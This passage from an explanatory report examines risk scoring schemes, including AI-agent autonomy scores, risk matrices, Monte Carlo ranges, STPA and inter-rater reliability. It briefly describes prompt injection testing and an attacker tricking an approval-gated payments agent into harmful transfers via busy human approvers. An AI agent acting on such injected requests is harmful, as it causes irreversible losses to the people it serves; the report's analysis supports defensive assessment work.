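To see how stable the scores were, Muhammad and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations for each of ten of the groups, five with high scores and five with low ones. In each run, they drew likelihood and impact at random from within about 10% of their original values, drew the modifiers from bell curves with standard deviations between 0.02 and 0.05, and recalculated the score. The resulting scores had standard deviations of only 0.011 to 0.015, and the researchers concluded that the baseline estimates were stable for most groups.

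The small spread follows mostly from the narrow ranges chosen for the inputs. A weighted sum multiplies each input's spread by its weight, so a standard deviation of 0.04 in residual risk becomes 0.006 in the score. Independent errors also partly cancel out, so the five modifiers together give a standard deviation of 0.010. That accounts for most of the reported spread, even with likelihood and impact held fixed. If one cautious assessor rated all five modifiers too high, the errors wouldn't cancel and the spread from the modifiers would roughly double.

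The simulation shows that small errors in the inputs cause small errors in the score, but it provides no evidence that real assessors' errors are that small. The researchers acknowledge that the model doesn't fully carry uncertainty in the subjective modifier values through to the score.

The simulation also left out six groups whose tier could change with a small spread in scores. These groups, which include false outputs and misconfigured access points, each scored 0.705, just above the 0.70 line between Moderate and High. With the same input ranges, their scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.014, so they would fall into the Moderate tier in more than a third of the runs.

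The weights stayed fixed throughout, although changing them can have a much larger effect. Suppose an organisation gives all six factors the same weight:

| Chatbot failures | Default weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory outcomes | 0.770 (High) | 0.717 (High) |
| False outputs and five other groups | 0.705 (High) | 0.686 (Moderate) |
| The two groups with a likelihood of 0 | 0.438 (Low) | 0.558 (Moderate) |

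The two lowest groups rise by 0.12, more than ten times the standard deviation in the simulation. Equal weights have as much justification as the defaults.

Some of the published conclusions don't match the formula. Muhammad and colleagues report that lowering residual risk from 0.60 to 0.55 raised one group's scores by 0.02 to 0.03, but under the formula it would lower them by 0.0075. They also describe some groups as much more sensitive than others to certain modifiers, but in a weighted sum with fixed weights, the same change in a modifier changes every group's score by the same amount.

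### The Degree of Autonomy score

Banks keep inventories of the models they use and test the most consequential ones most thoroughly. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) proposes a score for adding AI agents to these inventories. Assessors rate the worst harm an agent could cause from 1 to 10 and the agent's autonomy from 1 to 5.

| Autonomy | Human oversight |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person approves every action |
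| 2 | A person can step in, but the action goes ahead after a set time |
| 3 | A person reviews summary logs every day |
| 4 | People see only the exceptions |
| 5 | Nobody reviews individual actions |

Each of the agent's tools also adds points. A tool that only reads internal data adds 0.5, and one that reads external data adds 1. A tool whose changes people can reverse adds 2.5, and one that takes irreversible actions, such as wire transfers, adds 5. The total can't exceed 20. The score is then:

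Score = 0.6 × (impact × autonomy) + 0.4 × tool points

The maximum score is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 are in Tier 1, those that score at least 15.2 are in Tier 2, and the rest are in Tier 3. Before deployment, Tier 1 agents must undergo simulated prompt injection attacks and other demanding tests, while Tier 3 agents need only a check of the distribution of their outputs.

Narayanan and Nagaraj scored 17 invented agents, including these four:

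| Agent | Impact | Autonomy | Tool points | Score | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade execution | 10 | 5 | 13 | 35.2 | 1 |
| Capital reporting | 10 | 4 | 12.5 | 29.0 | 1 |
| Collateral valuation | 7 | 3 | 8 | 15.8 | 2 |
| Document indexing | 2 | 1 | 20 | 9.2 | 3 |

The cap exists because of agents like the document indexer, which has 60 tools, all limited to reading internal data. Without a cap, those tools would add 30 points. Adding those points to impact × autonomy would give a score of 32, higher than most of the other agents in the inventory would get. Narayanan and Nagaraj call this the dominance problem, in which a long list of harmless tools outweighs every other factor.

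With the cap, tools can add at most 8 points to the final score, so they can't lift a low-impact agent out of Tier 3 by themselves. They can still raise the tier of an agent near a boundary, although the paper's summary says that the number of tools alone can never do this. For example, an agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 4 starts with 24 points, which is Tier 2. Giving it 23 read-only tools brings it to 28.6, which is Tier 1.

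The weights of 0.6 and 0.4 are also design choices, but the tiers in this inventory don't depend much on them. If the boundaries stay at the same percentages of the maximum, all 17 agents keep their tiers for any weight on impact × autonomy from 0.5 to 0.8. At 0.4, the document indexer rises to Tier 2 and the capital reporter falls to Tier 2. A real inventory might have more agents close to the boundaries, which would make its tiers more sensitive to the weights.

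Autonomy affects the score far more here than in AIVSS. If a person had to approve every trade, the trade execution agent's score would fall from 35.2 to 11.2, moving it from the top tier to the bottom one. The true fall would be even larger, because autonomy also counts towards the impact rating, where a 10 by definition describes an agent that acts without human confirmation.

An agent whose every action needs approval can score at most 14, so it always falls in Tier 3, even if it can make irreversible transfers. This is risky because people often approve harmful requests. Such an agent would not undergo the prompt injection tests, although an attacker who tricked it would only need a busy employee to approve a plausible request.

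The score also barely accounts for the time left to intervene. The payments agent from the earlier example has an autonomy of 2 because each payment goes through after a hold. With an impact of 10, one irreversible tool and one internal read-only tool, it scores 14.2, which puts it in Tier 3. The score is the same whether the hold lasts 10 minutes or 2, although the yearly chance of harm was more than three times as high with the 2-minute hold.

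### When one factor is zero or extreme

The three schemes use different scales, which makes their rules hard to compare directly. Suppose an assessor rates only two things from 0 to 1, the danger of a flaw and the agent's autonomy. The assessor can average the two ratings, multiply them or, as AIVSS does, raise the danger rating part of the way to 1 by adding (1 − danger) × autonomy.

| Danger | Autonomy | Average | Product | Gap-filling |
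|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Averaging lets a high rating offset a low one, so a harmless flaw in a very autonomous agent looks moderately risky. Multiplying gives zero if any rating is zero. Gap-filling gives the maximum score if any rating is at its maximum, so the same flaw looks very risky.

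If the inputs were real probabilities, the right rule would depend on how the harm comes about. Multiplication is correct when the harm requires several events, such as an attack starting, the attack succeeding and nobody stopping it, provided each probability is estimated given that the earlier events have happened. Gap-filling gives the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. The earlier example of an attacker with three independent routes used the same calculation.

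Addition works for separate losses, because the expected loss from two failures is the sum of the expected losses from each. It can also work for ratings that rise in roughly tenfold steps, as in the car standard. CORTEX's modifiers fit neither case, because regulatory oversight and likelihood have no common unit in which to add them. There are also other objections to calculating with ratings as if they were quantities.

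An agent's autonomy usually matters because it removes a chance to stop the harm a flaw could cause. This favours multiplying the two factors over treating them as independent routes to the same harm. The Degree of Autonomy score comes closest to this, but lowering autonomy from 5 to 1 divides impact × autonomy by five, which implies that human approval prevents 80% of the harm. Both observed rates were lower, with Anthropic's testers stopping about 14% of dangerous commands and Yan's participants stopping 60% of excessive actions.

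A wrong rating can also distort the score most under multiplication, because one mistaken zero makes the product zero however high the other ratings are. The autonomy scale avoids this by starting at 1. If it ran from 0 to 4, the impact of an agent that requires approval would be multiplied by zero, and only its tool points would count.

Autonomy that prevents harm cannot lower a system's AIVSS or Degree of Autonomy score. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system acts without approval in a situation where a mistake could kill. With an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 5, it would score at least 30 points and belong in Tier 1. An assessor could instead multiply by the chance that neither a person nor a safeguard stops the harm in time. The aircraft would then score lower with the system than without it, and the payments agent would score lower with a 10-minute hold than with a 2-minute one.

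## Errors that come from treating ratings as numbers

Unlike probabilities, ordinal ratings often can't be multiplied to give a meaningful result. Designers could label the same four levels 1, 2, 3 and 4 or 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 without changing their order, but the products would differ. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) points out that people wouldn't try to multiply the words "high" and "low", but that multiplying them seems reasonable once each word has a number.

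### How a matrix reverses a ranking

The most influential critique is Cox's *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), which compares matrix ratings with expected harm, the true probability multiplied by the true severity. Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The other pairs get either the same rating or ratings whose ranges of expected harm overlap.

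Overlapping ranges can put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose an assessor measures probability and severity from 0 to 1 and divides each scale into five equal bands, rated 1 to 5.

| | Probability | Severity | Cell | Product of ratings | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.39 | 0.39 | (2,2) | 4 | 0.152 |
| Risk B | 0.41 | 0.21 | (3,2) | 6 | 0.086 |

Risk B ranks higher than Risk A, although its expected harm is 57% of A's. A is near the top of both its bands and B is near the bottom of both, but the ratings don't show this. Adding the ratings gives A a total of 4 and B a total of 5, so B still ranks higher.

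The error can be larger when the top band has no upper limit. Krisper repeats an example based on an older edition of the military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating, so the second machine gets the higher risk level because its individual spills are bigger. But the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

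### When a coin toss does better

A matrix can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains Cox's example of a matrix that rates frequency and severity as either high or low. A risk is High if both are high, Medium if only one is, and Low if neither is.

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1 and are split at 0.5, and that frequency and severity always add up to 0.75. Here are four such risks:

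| Frequency | Severity | Matrix rating | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | Medium | 0.065 |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | Low | 0.135 |
| 0.35 | 0.40 | Low | 0.140 |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | Medium | 0.090 |

Both Low risks have a higher expected harm than either Medium one. The same pattern holds for all Low and Medium risks on this line, because the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, and here the equal pairs are in the Low cell. Whenever the matrix gives two of these risks different ratings, it ranks them wrongly, whereas ranking them at random would be right half the time.

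Whether this happens depends on where the designers put the boundaries, as well as on the negative correlation. If frequency and severity added up to 1.25 instead, the middle of the line would be in the High cell and the matrix would rank the risks correctly.

Vatanpour and colleagues expect negative correlations between frequency and severity to be common because organisations work hardest to prevent the worst accidents. They tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood, using Canadian data from 1987 to 1996. The correlation was strongly negative, at −0.81, but using the matrix led to no serious errors. Both infections rated medium had a higher calculated risk than all ten rated low. Within the low group, though, the highest risk was about 1,000 times the lowest.

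The researchers had to invent four more infections, based on a curve fitted to the data, to produce a reversal. Two of these were rated medium with risk values of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real virus with an estimated value of 10 was rated low. The study shows that the error can occur with realistic numbers, but not that it is common. The test was also limited because the real data contained no infections rated high.

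### What a third factor does

With more factors, rounding can distort the ranking in more places. Suppose the company's AI agent pays suppliers from an account holding $5 million, and assessors rate two versions of the agent on three factors, again using five equal bands.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a harmful payment starts | 39% (rated 2) | 41% (rated 3) |
| Chance that the response is too late | 39% (rated 2) | 21% (rated 2) |
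| Share of the account lost | 39% (rated 2) | 21% (rated 2) |
| Product of ratings | 8 | 12 |
| Expected yearly loss | $297,000 | $90,000 |

Agent B gets the higher score, although its expected loss is only 30% of the other agent's. The lower-ranked risk is more than three times as bad as the higher-ranked one, whereas in the two-factor example it was less than twice as bad.

Another error is to add factors that measure nearly the same thing, which counts it more than once. Suppose a scheme adds a severity rating and an autonomy rating. A fully autonomous system that can do little harm gets 1 + 5 = 6, and a dangerous system that acts alone only occasionally gets 5 + 2 = 7. The designers then add ratings for weak oversight and short reaction time, and both match the autonomy rating for each system. The totals become 16 and 11, so the nearly harmless system ranks above the dangerous one.

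Krisper notes that two factors that always have the same value provide no more information than one. Analysts with numerical data can test for such correlations and correct for them, but coarse ratings make them hard to detect.

Relabelling the levels can also change the order in which systems rank. In the table below, system X has one factor at the highest of five levels and two at the lowest. System Y has two factors at the third level and one at the second.

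| Labels for the five levels | Total for X | Total for Y | Higher-ranked system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 | Y |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 | 16 + 1 + 1 = 18 | 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 | X |

Both sets of labels rank the levels in the same order, so an ordinal scale gives no reason to prefer either. To choose between them, designers need to know how much worse each level is than the one below it.

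### Three drilling accidents

Oil companies have used risk matrices for many years. In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel tested one from a published drilling example. The matrix rates the probability and cost of three possible accidents from 1 to 6, then multiplies the two ratings for each accident.

Some companies give the worst level the highest number, while others give it the lowest. Of the 30 industry papers that Thomas and colleagues reviewed, 25 used rising scales and five used falling ones. The table shows the results for both types of scale, with ranks in brackets. The last column is each probability multiplied by the midpoint of the cost range, or by an assumed $50 million for a blowout.

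| Accident | Probability | Cost | Rising scale | Falling scale | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe loss of drilling fluid | 40% | $1 million to $5 million | 5 × 4 = 20 (1st) | 2 × 3 = 6 (2nd) | $1.2 million |
| Loss of well control | 10% | $5 million to $20 million | 3 × 5 = 15 (2nd) | 4 × 2 = 8 (3rd) | $1.25 million |
| Blowout | 5% | Over $20 million | 2 × 6 = 12 (3rd) | 5 × 1 = 5 (1st) | $2.5 million |

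Reversing the numbers moves the blowout from last place to first, although nothing about the well has changed. The rising scale, which most of the papers used, ranks the accidents in the reverse order of their expected losses. Adding the ratings would at least give the same ranking whichever way the scales run, because reversing both scales reverses the totals.

Small changes to the boundaries between levels had a similar effect. Thomas and colleagues kept the lowest cost boundary at $100,000 and made each later boundary a fixed multiple of the one before. With the falling scale, they got these rankings:

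| Multiple | Highest cost level starts at | Ranking, worst first |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | $8.1 million | Fluid loss and well control tied, then blowout |
| 3.2 | $10.5 million | Well control, blowout, fluid loss |
| 3.4 | $13.4 million | Blowout, fluid loss, well control |

With the rising scale, moving the cost boundaries made no difference, but moving the probability boundaries did. There is no rule for whether the multiple should be 3.0 or 3.4, so a company could change its priorities without realising it had made a choice.

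Ratings also hide how far apart risks are. A blowout is assumed to cost four times as much as losing control of the well, but their cost ratings are 6 and 5. A $50 billion disaster would also get a 6. Thomas and colleagues measured this distortion by dividing the proportional change in the real quantity by the proportional change in the rating. An undistorted scale would give 1, but one paper's matrix averaged 96 for cost and 5,935 for probability.

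The review shows that experienced engineers published matrices with these flaws. All 30 papers broke at least one of the design rules Cox had proposed. The review covered only papers that promoted matrices as good practice and included a worked example, so it doesn't show how often oil companies make bad decisions because of matrices.

### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices mostly accept the mathematical criticisms but value the discussion that a matrix prompts. Julian Talbot (2018), a risk consultant, acknowledges that a matrix can mislead when its users are inexperienced or biased, but he considers it very effective for getting timely results in a workshop and presenting them. It makes people agree on what could go wrong, helps them focus on the largest risks and leaves a record that others can question. Vatanpour and colleagues also recommend keeping matrices, as long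 as the results inform decisions without determining them.

Matrices are also attractive when data are scarce. An assessor may have good reasons to think one AI agent is easier to trick than another without being able to say how likely either is to be tricked, as a percentage. Asking for a percentage could produce a guess that looks like a measurement.

When Bratvold presented the drilling results, practitioners raised a similar objection, that matrices were good communication tools despite their flaws, according to Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix*. He replied that using them means "we are having the wrong conversation". This is too strong as a general claim, since even his own paper concedes that any method that gets people to discuss risks will be helpful.

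A risk matrix doesn't guarantee a useful discussion. For *A System-Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis*, Gregorian and Yoo (2021) interviewed 23 people who work on risk in and around the US Department of Defense. Some described "pencil-whipping", which means filling in the forms without intending to reduce the risk. Presenters sometimes prepared briefings to please their superiors, and organisations working on the same programme misunderstood each other because their matrices differed.

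The defence is strongest for the ratings themselves and for tables that set a policy. The car standard's table, for example, determines how carefully engineers must work, and people can debate each cell on its merits. The defence is much weaker for multiplying ratings and ranking projects by the result, because a team can have the same discussion and keep the same records without doing any arithmetic.

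### Design rules that prevent the worst reversals

Cox also proposed rules for designing a matrix. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains the three requirements behind them:

- Every risk at the highest level must have a higher expected harm than every risk at the lowest.
- A small increase in probability and severity must not move a risk straight from the lowest level to the highest.
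- Risks with equal expected harm should get the same level. No grid can fully achieve this, because lines of equal expected harm are curved and cell boundaries are straight, so Cox applied the requirement only to the highest and lowest levels.

Cox proved that these requirements leave only one possible layout for a four-by-four matrix with three risk levels:

| Probability | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
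|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 3 | Low | Medium | High | High |
| 2 | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 1 | Low | Low | Low | Low |

If each scale runs from 0 to 1 in equal bands, expected harm is at most 0.25 in the Low cells and at least 0.25 in the High cells. Medium risks range from about 0.06 to 0.5, so they overlap with both. The matrix is therefore certain to rank two risks correctly only when one is High and the other is Low. If risks are spread evenly over the grid, only about 22% of random pairs meet this condition, though many of the others will also be ranked correctly.

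The layout can badly underrate catastrophic risks. Its whole bottom row is Low, so a 24% chance of the worst possible harm gets the lowest risk level, even if that harm is a million deaths and the expected toll is therefore 240,000. The military grid avoids this by rating a death Medium even when it is Improbable. That breaks Cox's rules, but it makes sense if officials want to look at every hazard that could kill.

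Bands that rise in equal multiples suit such risks better, because the lowest band can be reserved for very small probabilities. Suppose each band on both scales covers a tenfold range, and assessors add the two ratings. If two totals differ by 2 or more, the risk with the higher total always has the higher expected harm. If they differ by 1, the risk with the lower total may have the higher expected harm, but by no more than a factor of ten. With three such factors, the totals must differ by at least 3 before the order is certain, and if they differ by 1, the risk with the lower total may be greater by a factor of up to 100.

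These guarantees apply only if every band has an upper and a lower limit and probability × severity is the right formula. Primatech, a process safety company, advises designers to work out which model of risk their matrix assumes before they assign levels to cells. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a scheme for drinking water in Alberta that gives each level a numerical value and uses the products to lay out the matrix. They think this probably avoids worse-than-random results, provided the values are valid.

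### How people read matrices

Even a well-designed matrix can mislead people who don't notice that each level is a multiple of the one below it. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey in which 93% of ecologists correctly read graphs with ordinary scales, but only 56% did so when the scales rose in multiples.

Sutherland and colleagues ran two online experiments with 2,699 people. In the first, 1,426 members of the British public saw information about imaginary floods as an ordinary matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the worst corner, or a short text. Each likelihood level was about five times as likely as the one below. Participants answered questions such as which of two floods had its likelihood reduced more. Someone who treats the levels as evenly spaced will get this wrong, because a one-level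 reduction near the top of the scale is much larger than one near the bottom.

The matrices were not always better than text. In the second experiment, people understood the matrix better when its levels were labelled with numbers that multiplied at each step, such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, instead of 1 to 5. Changing the shape of the cells seemed to help less. None of the designs changed people's preference for reducing a flood's impact over reducing its likelihood.

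Colours may also influence decisions. *Color and Risk Evaluation*, a blog post, cites experiments in which people were sometimes tempted to choose a safeguard that moved a risk into a better colour, even when another choice was at least as good. The effect didn't appear consistently, and the experimenters called the evidence preliminary. If the effect is real, a company might pay to move a risk just across a colour boundary and neglect a larger reduction that would leave the colour unchanged.

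### Ranges instead of ratings

Krisper would replace ratings with numerical ranges. Instead of rating a loss "high", an assessor would give a range that is 90% likely to contain the true figure. Monte Carlo simulation, the repeated random sampling also used to test CORTEX, would then combine these ranges into a range of outcomes rather than a single score.

Suppose the assessors of the payments agent give these estimates:

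| Factor | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance that a harmful payment starts | 6% | 2% to 18% |
| Chance that the response is too late | 20% | 10% to 40% |
| Average loss after a late response | $400,000 | $100,000 to $1.6 million |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives an expected loss of $4,800 a year. If each estimate follows a lognormal distribution and the errors are independent, the 90% range runs from about $700 to $32,000. But one overlooked fact, such as a highly skilled attacker, might make all three estimates too low. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the range widens to between $200 and $115,000. Three ratings of "medium" would not show this uncertainty or how it depends on correlation.

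Analysts can also calculate the chance of losing more than any given amount and compare it with what the organisation will tolerate. For example, a company might accept a 10% yearly chance of losing more than $50,000 but only a 0.1% chance of losing more than $1 million. The organisation still has to choose these limits, as Krisper acknowledges, but managers can debate them in dollars.

This method requires more of assessors, who have to express each judgement in real units, decide how wide the range should be and say which factors depend on each other. They also need practice at judging uncertainty, because people whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time will produce results that look too certain. The probabilistic framework for AI by Wisakanto and colleagues requires less, since assessors only have to choose a broad likelihood band.

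Numbers don't prevent every error either. Cox's earlier example of attackers who strike when defences are down used real probabilities, but multiplying their averages still gave the wrong ranking. A simulation also can't include a danger that nobody thought of, and Krisper concedes that missing factors are a problem for both numerical methods and matrices.

### Rating the safeguards instead of the probability

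In their MIT thesis, US military officers Gregorian and Yoo try to avoid estimating probability at all. They point to the Boeing 787, whose designers predicted one battery failure per 10 million flight hours, but two batteries caught fire within the first 52,000 hours.

Their method builds on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which treats accidents as failures of control. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of which people and components control which others. They then look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a loss in some circumstances. For the payments agent, these might include paying an unverified account or releasing a held payment too soon. Finally, they describe how each unsafe action could happen, including cases where every component works as designed.

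For each of these scenarios, Gregorian and Yoo give points for the safeguards:

| Type of safeguard | Points |
|---|---|
| A design change that makes the scenario less likely | 3 |
| Detection followed by an automatic or human response | 2 |
| Training and procedures | 1 |

Several safeguards of the same type count only once, so the maximum total is 6. The total replaces the probability rating in the military grid, with 0 corresponding to Frequent and 6 to Improbable. A scenario that the safeguards make impossible counts as Eliminated.

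Assessors need no accident statistics, so they can begin before a detailed design exists. But they must complete an STPA first, which requires people who understand the whole system and may produce more than a hundred scenarios. Gregorian and Yoo also recommend that the people who propose and score the safeguards not judge how far those safeguards reduce severity, because they may overrate their own ideas.

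The scoring still treats ratings as numbers. Detection and training together earn 3 points, the same as a design change, although nobody has shown that they work equally well. An alert to trained employees earns those 3 points whether they have 10 minutes or 2 minutes to cancel a payment. Gregorian and Yoo acknowledge that another scale might be more accurate, but chose this one because it is easy to use.

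The severity calculation has a worse flaw. Assessors rate how severe the harm would be with each safeguard alone, from 1 (Catastrophic) to 4 (Negligible), then average these ratings and round down. Gregorian and Yoo give the example of a mountain path with a steep drop. A safety net would reduce the severity of a fall from catastrophic to negligible, so its rating is 4. A guard rail makes a fall less likely but no less severe, so its rating is 1.

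With only the net, the severity is 4 and the design change earns 3 points, a combination the military grid rates as Low. If the park then adds the guard rail, the points stay at 3 because both are design changes, but the average severity is 2.5, which rounds down to 2. The rating rises to Serious, even though hikers are safer. Averaging caused a similar problem in the first AIVSS formula. Using the severity that remains with all the safeguards in place would fix the error.

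The scenarios are useful even without the points. A company could use STPA to look for ways its payments agent might cause harm, including some that a simulation would otherwise leave out, and then estimate numerical ranges for the most serious ones.

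## Whether different assessors reach the same score

Points, tables and numerical ranges all begin with someone's judgement. Before asking whether a score is right, users of a risk matrix can make two simpler checks: whether experts think the matrix contains the right factors, and whether people who assess the same case separately give it the same score.

### Whether experts accept the factors

Content validity is the degree to which a scheme covers what matters and leaves out what doesn't. To test it, designers can ask a panel of specialists how relevant each factor is and drop the factors that most of them reject. Designers also have to ask what is missing, because specialists who only rate the listed factors may overlook the gaps.

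In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a process could fail and rates each one for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* reports a hospital study in which researchers showed such analyses of the use of two antibiotics to other health professionals, who named possible failures that the original teams had not listed. The teams had also left out missed doses, although these were the most common failure in the hospital's own incident database.

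AI risk scoring schemes use very different factors. AIVSS scores an agent's memory and its ability to modify itself, CORTEX has no factor for autonomy, and CERT/CC's table has no input for the intervention window. Outside experts could judge which omissions matter most.

### Agreement beyond chance

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which different assessors give the same case the same score. The simplest measure is the share of cases on which they agree, but it can mislead when most cases get the same rating. Suppose assessors A and B separately rate 100 AI systems:

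| | B: Low | B: Medium | B: High | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Low | 80 | 6 | 1 | 87 |
| A: Medium | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| A: High | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 87 | 10 | 3 | 100 |

The two assessors agree on 84 systems, but they would agree on about 77 if they assigned their ratings at random, because each rates 87 systems Low. Of the 20 systems that at least one of them rates above Low, they agree on only 4.

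Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. Its weighted version also counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones:

Weighted kappa = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

With linear weights, a one-level disagreement counts as 1 point and a two-level disagreement as 2. The assessors differ by one level on 14 systems and by two levels on 2, for a total of 18 points. Random ratings in the same proportions would produce about 28.4 points: 17.4 from Low–Medium pairs, 0.6 from Medium–High pairs and 10.4 from Low–High pairs. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 18 ÷ 28.4 = 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Squaring the distances between levels would raise kappa to 0.43, so two kappas are comparable only if they use the same weights.

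A kappa of 0.61 or higher is commonly called "substantial" agreement. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025), which proposes a way to check language models that score risk, sets 0.61 as the minimum and requires a higher value for high-risk cases. It also recommends reporting raw agreement alongside kappa, because kappa can look low when nearly all cases fall into one category. If the same 16 disagreements had occurred among systems spread evenly over the three levels, weighted kappa would have been about 0.80. Many studies instead use Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that can handle more than two assessors.

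### Repeat scoring with CVSS

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues had 196 CVSS users each score four software weaknesses with version 3.1. The participants had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average. The study focused on three metrics that experienced users had called difficult.

| Metric | Weakness | How assessors answered |
|---|---|---|
| User Interaction: must a victim do something? | Malicious script that runs when the victim clicks a link | 76% yes |
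| User Interaction | Malicious script stored on a web page, which runs for every visitor | 58% yes |
| Attack Vector: where does the attack come from? | Flaw in the Chrome browser | 70% network, 30% local |
| Attack Vector | Flaw in Adobe Acrobat, triggered by a malicious PDF | 40% network, 60% local |
| Scope: does the harm reach beyond the flawed component? | Each of five weaknesses | About 40% yes, 60% no |

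Scope caused the most disagreement. One participant wrote, "If you ask 10 people for their opinion you get 10 coin tosses." Version 4.0 has no Scope metric, and assessors instead rate harm to other systems separately, but the study came too early to show whether this helps.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same weaknesses again, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeat ratings, 51 were in a different band from the original rating. An organisation can therefore get inconsistent scores even if it always uses the same assessor.

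Years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference to accuracy. Participants who consulted the official documentation while scoring did better, but about 30% of all participants had never read it. One participant reported choosing an attack route arbitrarily to force the score down to Low.

The researchers deliberately picked difficult metrics, so CVSS as a whole may be more consistent than these figures indicate. But they cite an earlier study of CVSS version 2 in which 384 people scored flaws mostly chosen at random, and 38% of their ratings fell in a different severity band from the US government's published score. AIVSS starts from a CVSS score, so any inconsistency in that score carries over to AIVSS.

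### Ratings in safety engineering

Safety engineers also disagree with each other and with their own earlier ratings. In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) attribute this to differences in what experts know and assume about a hazard. They criticise the car safety standard ISO 26262 for giving sample tables but no method for choosing the ratings.

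Assessors can reach different scores partly because of how the levels are worded. One exposure level in the standard covers situations that most drivers meet a few times a year, and the next covers those that an average driver meets at least once a month. Krisper asks where the border between them lies. If people drive on snow eight times a year, an assessor could reasonably choose either level. A word such as "unlikely" with no frequency attached leaves even more room for disagreement, as the gap between NASA's lowest likelihood rating and the military's showed.

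Krisper also points out that engineers can define exposure either by how often a situation occurs or by the share of operating time it takes up. Suppose a car crosses a railway on almost every drive but spends only 0.3% of its driving time on the tracks. Its exposure rating is 4 by frequency and 2 by time. For a potentially fatal fault that fewer than 90% of drivers could control, the frequency rating gives integrity level D and the time rating gives B.

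Assessors can reach different scores without anyone making a mistake. In *A bi-institutional multi-disciplinary failure mode and effects analysis*, staff at two hospitals rated possible failures in the same type of radiotherapy. A corrupted spreadsheet for calculating treatment time ranked first at one hospital and 15th at the other, probably in part because the second hospital had extra checks that could catch the error. A fair test of agreement therefore has to give every assessor the same system and the same assumptions about safeguards.

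In *A technology‐specific risk analysis of surface guided radiation therapy*, two physicists scored each failure separately and then settled their differences in discussion with the team. They did not formally record those differences, so readers see only the agreed scores and cannot tell how far apart the original scores were.

### People scoring AI risks

Assessors using AIVSS, a composite AI score, largely agreed in one test. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, had eight people from universities and industry apply AIVSS version 0.5 to 25 threats. Each person rated five of the threats plus half of the other 20. They filled in the CVSS metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the severity bands from their answers. Two raters' answers produced the same band for a threat 92.3% of the time. Krippendorff's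 alpha was 0.80, but with so few threats its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.52 to 0.98.

The raters could agree on the band while scoring the factors differently. In version 0.5, a half-point change in one factor moves the final score by about 0.24, while the Medium band runs from 4.0 to 6.9. Two raters could differ by half a point on six of the ten factors, end up about 1.5 points apart and still both report Medium. OWASP has since replaced the formula, so the result may not apply to version 0.8.

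Agreement can be much worse when ratings depend on people's values. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) had three experts rate an AI's responses on mental health. Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses, and alpha was about zero for both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The experts held different views about what an AI should do in this field, so their disagreement was not just a matter of applying a shared standard carelessly. Clearer definitions may not resolve that kind of disagreement.

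The published worked cases for the AI schemes MATRA, CORTEX and the Degree of Autonomy score don't test whether different assessors agree. Each scheme's designers rated their own examples, which can't show whether anyone else would give the same ratings.

Small disagreements between assessors can change the result in these schemes. An assessor who rated the payments agent's autonomy 3 instead of 2 would raise its Degree of Autonomy score from 14.2 to 20.2, moving it from Tier 3 to well inside Tier 2.

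### Language models as assessors

Language models can score thousands of cases cheaply, but their ratings cannot yet safely replace an engineer's. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, on car hazards from industrial safety analyses under ISO 26262. Two safety engineers had reviewed each case, with about 90% raw agreement, and a senior colleague had settled their disagreements.

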